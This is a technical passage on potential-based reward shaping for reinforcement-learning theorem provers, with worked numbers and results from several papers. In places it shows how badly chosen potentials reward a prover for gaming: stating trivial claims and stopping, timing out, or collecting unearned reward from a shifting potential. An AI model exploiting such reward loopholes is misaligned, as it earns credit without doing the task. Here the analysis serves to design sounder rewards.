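Adding provabilities is by far the worst option. A prover that reaches C, states ten trivial claims and stops gains 10.5 − 0.4 = 10.1, about ten times the reward for a proof. With the product or the minimum, the potential left when the prover stops can never exceed 1.

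The negative potentials make a timeout worse than a finished proof, as the designer may have intended, but the penalty grows with the number of open goals, so it discourages ambitious proofs. For example, under a count potential with c = 0.1, an induction that succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves six goals open averages 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.20. Cautious rewriting that succeeds only 30% of the time but leaves one goal open when it fails averages 0.3 − 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.23. The rewriting therefore scores higher, although the induction proves more theorems.

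The repair gives the failed induction +0.6 at the timeout. This mostly offsets the negative shaping reward the prover received when it opened the goals, rather than rewarding it for failing. A designer who wants to penalize failure can add a fixed penalty to the real reward, as TacticZero does.

### Real ends and cuts in the data

Some timeouts interrupt a run without reaching an end state. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which depends on a time limit. In a racing game that terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly those laps, but if a time limit only interrupts the run, the agent should drive as if the race continued.

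*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends bootstrapping at such interruptions, which means that the learner adds its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. For a prover, a limit of 50 tactics is a real end of the attempt if it also applies in the final test, but only an interruption if its sole purpose is to free the hardware for the next theorem.

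The two cases need different potentials. A learner with shaping estimates V − Φ, not V. If it bootstraps at a cut, it adds γ^T (V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)), and the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T) cancels the potential exactly. Setting Φ(s_T) to 0 would break this. With V = 0.7, Φ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the last state contributes the following to the return:

| | Potential kept | Potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No bootstrapping | 0.9 (wrong) | 0 (correct for a real end) |
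| Bootstrapping | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 (correct for a cut) | −0.2 (wrong) |

Grześ requires a potential of 0 wherever a training episode stops, even if it stops after a fixed number of steps, and so do Müller and Kudenko. This is right for a learner that counts no reward after the stop, such as GRPO, which has no value estimate to bootstrap from.

If the limit on tactics is real, the number left is part of the state. Goal C needs seven tactics, so with six left its value is 0. A potential that accounts for the remaining budget can fall to 0 gradually, so the prover gets a signal before its last step that it is running out of tactics.

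### Potentials that change during training

A network that supplies the potential usually keeps learning while the prover trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe if the reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the learner arrived in s, and t' the time at which it arrives in s'. The number added on arrival in a state is then the number subtracted on departure, so the sum telescopes as before. (Their derivation covers endless sequences. Attempts that end still need potential 0 in the last state.)

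They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step had a reward of −1 and the goal a reward of 100. One learner drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for every state it entered. Another drew each potential between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which on average encouraged it to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than a learner without shaping. So a learner can converge while its potential is still changing.

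Suppose a prover reaches the state with only C open, which the network rates at 0.5, and an update lowers the rating to 0.3 before the next tactic. Subtracting 0.3 on departure would leave the prover with 0.2 of unearned reward. It could then gain reward by visiting goals that look easy at first but turn out to be hard. The code has to store the 0.5 on arrival and subtract that on departure.

If the network changes only between attempts, each attempt has a single potential and the problem does not arise. But the total −Φ(s_0) still changes from one version of the network to the next. A method like GRPO, which compares several attempts at one theorem, should score them all with the same version. Otherwise an attempt scored when the theorem was rated 0.4 gets 0.2 more reward than an identical attempt scored when it was rated 0.6.

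Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways to update the shaping rewards in stored experience. Recomputing only the potential of the arrival state breaks the telescoping sum. Recomputing both potentials with the current network gives a correct shaping reward for that network, but every update then changes the problem the learner is solving. Müller and Kudenko point out that a changing potential also makes the learner's values outdated. These values estimate Q* − Φ, so if a state's potential rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its learned values become 0.2 too high.

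Sources interpret the scope of the guarantee differently. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 theorem to improve its potential throughout training without biasing the learner towards worse policies. In Bahrpeyma's narrower reading, if the potential depends on the learner's parameters or stored data, the guarantee covers only an enlarged problem whose state includes them, not the original task. Bahrpeyma also notes that a learned potential won't automatically be 0 in end states, so the designer has to set it to 0 there.

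### The learner's own value estimate as the potential

A prover with a critic already has an estimate of V*, the ideal potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), use

Φ(s) = η · max Q(s, a)

where Q is the learner's current estimate, the maximum runs over the actions a, and the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. They prove that learning converges for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The proof bounds how much of an error survives each update by the factor |η| + γ|1 + η|, which has to stay below 1. In the limit the potential is η/(1 + η) times the true V*, so η = 1 would give half of V*.

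The proven range gives a prover almost no positive values to use. With γ = 0.99 the upper limit is 0.005, and it shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. Negative values are allowed, but they reverse the potential's ranking of proof states.

Values of η above the proven limit worked in practice. Adamczyk and colleagues added the method to a deep Q-network on 40 Atari games. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where they more than doubled, and fell in six. These figures use the best of six nonzero values of η for each game, which favours the shaped learner. Across all games, η ≈ 2 worked best, about 400 times the limit for γ = 0.99, and negative values did worse than no shaping. At η = 2 the factor in the proof is almost 5, so the theory no longer rules out growing errors. Nobody seems to have tried this on a theorem prover, where a critic's errors would also pass through the rule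 that combines the goals.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states changes no preference between policies, but it can decide whether a learner succeeds in the time available. Müller and Kudenko use the shift

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

which adds b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode. The first Q-learning update makes an action more attractive if its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init, where Q_init is the initial value of all actions. They therefore choose b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the ordinary reward per step. This removes the effect of both numbers, so the sign of the first update depends on the potential alone.

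They tested this in a grid world with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the exact distance to the goal, and episodes of at most 250 steps. When only the goal had a reward, only the matching value of b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step had a reward of −1, again only the matching value worked, but some runs converged quickly and others never did. With Q_init = 0, this b is 1 and the shift is −20, so the agent received a shaping reward of about 20 at every end state, including the arbitrary squares where an episode had timed out. The failed runs kept returning to such squares.

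Two experiments with deep Q-networks, also limited in time, gave similar results:

| Task | Reward per step | Values of b that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balance a pole) | +1 | 0 and below |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | −1 | 0 and 1, with 1 best |

With a positive b in Cart Pole, performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, no runs got stuck at timeouts.

The scale matters too. Reaching the goal should look good at first and any other ending bad, and Müller and Kudenko show that this requires

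r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_g − (1 − γ)Q_init

where r_g is the reward for reaching the goal. For a prover with a reward of 1 for success, 0 otherwise and Q_init = 0, no shift is necessary and the potential should lie between 0 and 1. The product and the minimum of provability estimates do, but their sum can exceed 1. Negative potentials make a timeout look good.

A designer can bring a goal-count potential into this range by setting Φ = 1 − 0.05n for states with n open goals, up to 19, and Φ = 0 whenever an episode ends. With γ = 0.99 and three goals open, the shaping reward for a timeout is then −0.85 instead of +0.15, and the shaping reward for an idle step is −0.0085 instead of +0.0015.

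If every tactic costs 1, the matching shift for γ = 0.99 is −100. The discounted potential for n remaining steps already contains it, because

−(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) = 100 · γ^n − 100

This potential is the product of the per-goal values γ^d, multiplied by 100 and shifted by −100. It needs no further shift, but the agent receives +100 when it times out with a hopeless goal open. Changing the scale doesn't fix this, because the bounds require r_g to be greater than r, and here both are −1. The designer has to add a reward for success or a penalty for failure.

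### Tactic-level penalties without a true potential

Kim and Yun trained two provers with seven billion parameters to write whole proofs, using GRPO with an extra reward for each tactic. In a correct proof, every tactic receives 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and everything after it receive −0.1. The training method subtracts the success rate of the attempts at that theorem and applies the result to the first token of the tactic. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics:

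| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Adding the tactic rewards to the outcome reward helped in three of the four columns and changed nothing in the fourth. The largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, or about three MiniF2F problems.

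Proofs that Lean could not check within 15 seconds counted as failures and received 0 for the outcome and for every tactic, so a slow proof scored slightly better than one with an error. Training with a limit of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds, which Kim and Yun attribute to the models learning to favor shorter proofs. A limit of 5 seconds was too short even for some simple proofs.

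Kim and Yun's potential, the chance of completing the partial proof, is an idealised model that they do not estimate. They state in an appendix that they claim no guarantee. They also show that the rewards of any single attempt are differences of some potential, which they construct by setting it to 0 at the end and working backwards. But this works for any list of rewards, because each attempt has its own potential.

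Suppose two five-tactic proof attempts share their first two tactics. One succeeds, so its remaining rewards are 1, 1 and 1, and the shared state after those two tactics has potential −3. The other makes its first error at the fourth tactic, so its remaining rewards are −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, and the same state has potential +0.25. The shaping theorem applies only if that state has a single potential. The attempts' total rewards also differ, at 5 and −0.35, whereas true shaping rewards would give both the same total. The training method doesn't add up these rewards along a proof. When Kim and Yun tried a version that did, STP-Lean's result on MiniF2F fell from 59.2% to 57.5%.

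One failed proof shows what these rewards miss. For a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about an unknown function f, the model wrote out nine special cases of the given equation and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle the remaining goal. Only `omega` and the tactics after it received the full penalty, because Lean had accepted all the earlier ones. A good provability estimate would have stayed low while the model listed special cases, so those steps would have received no credit.
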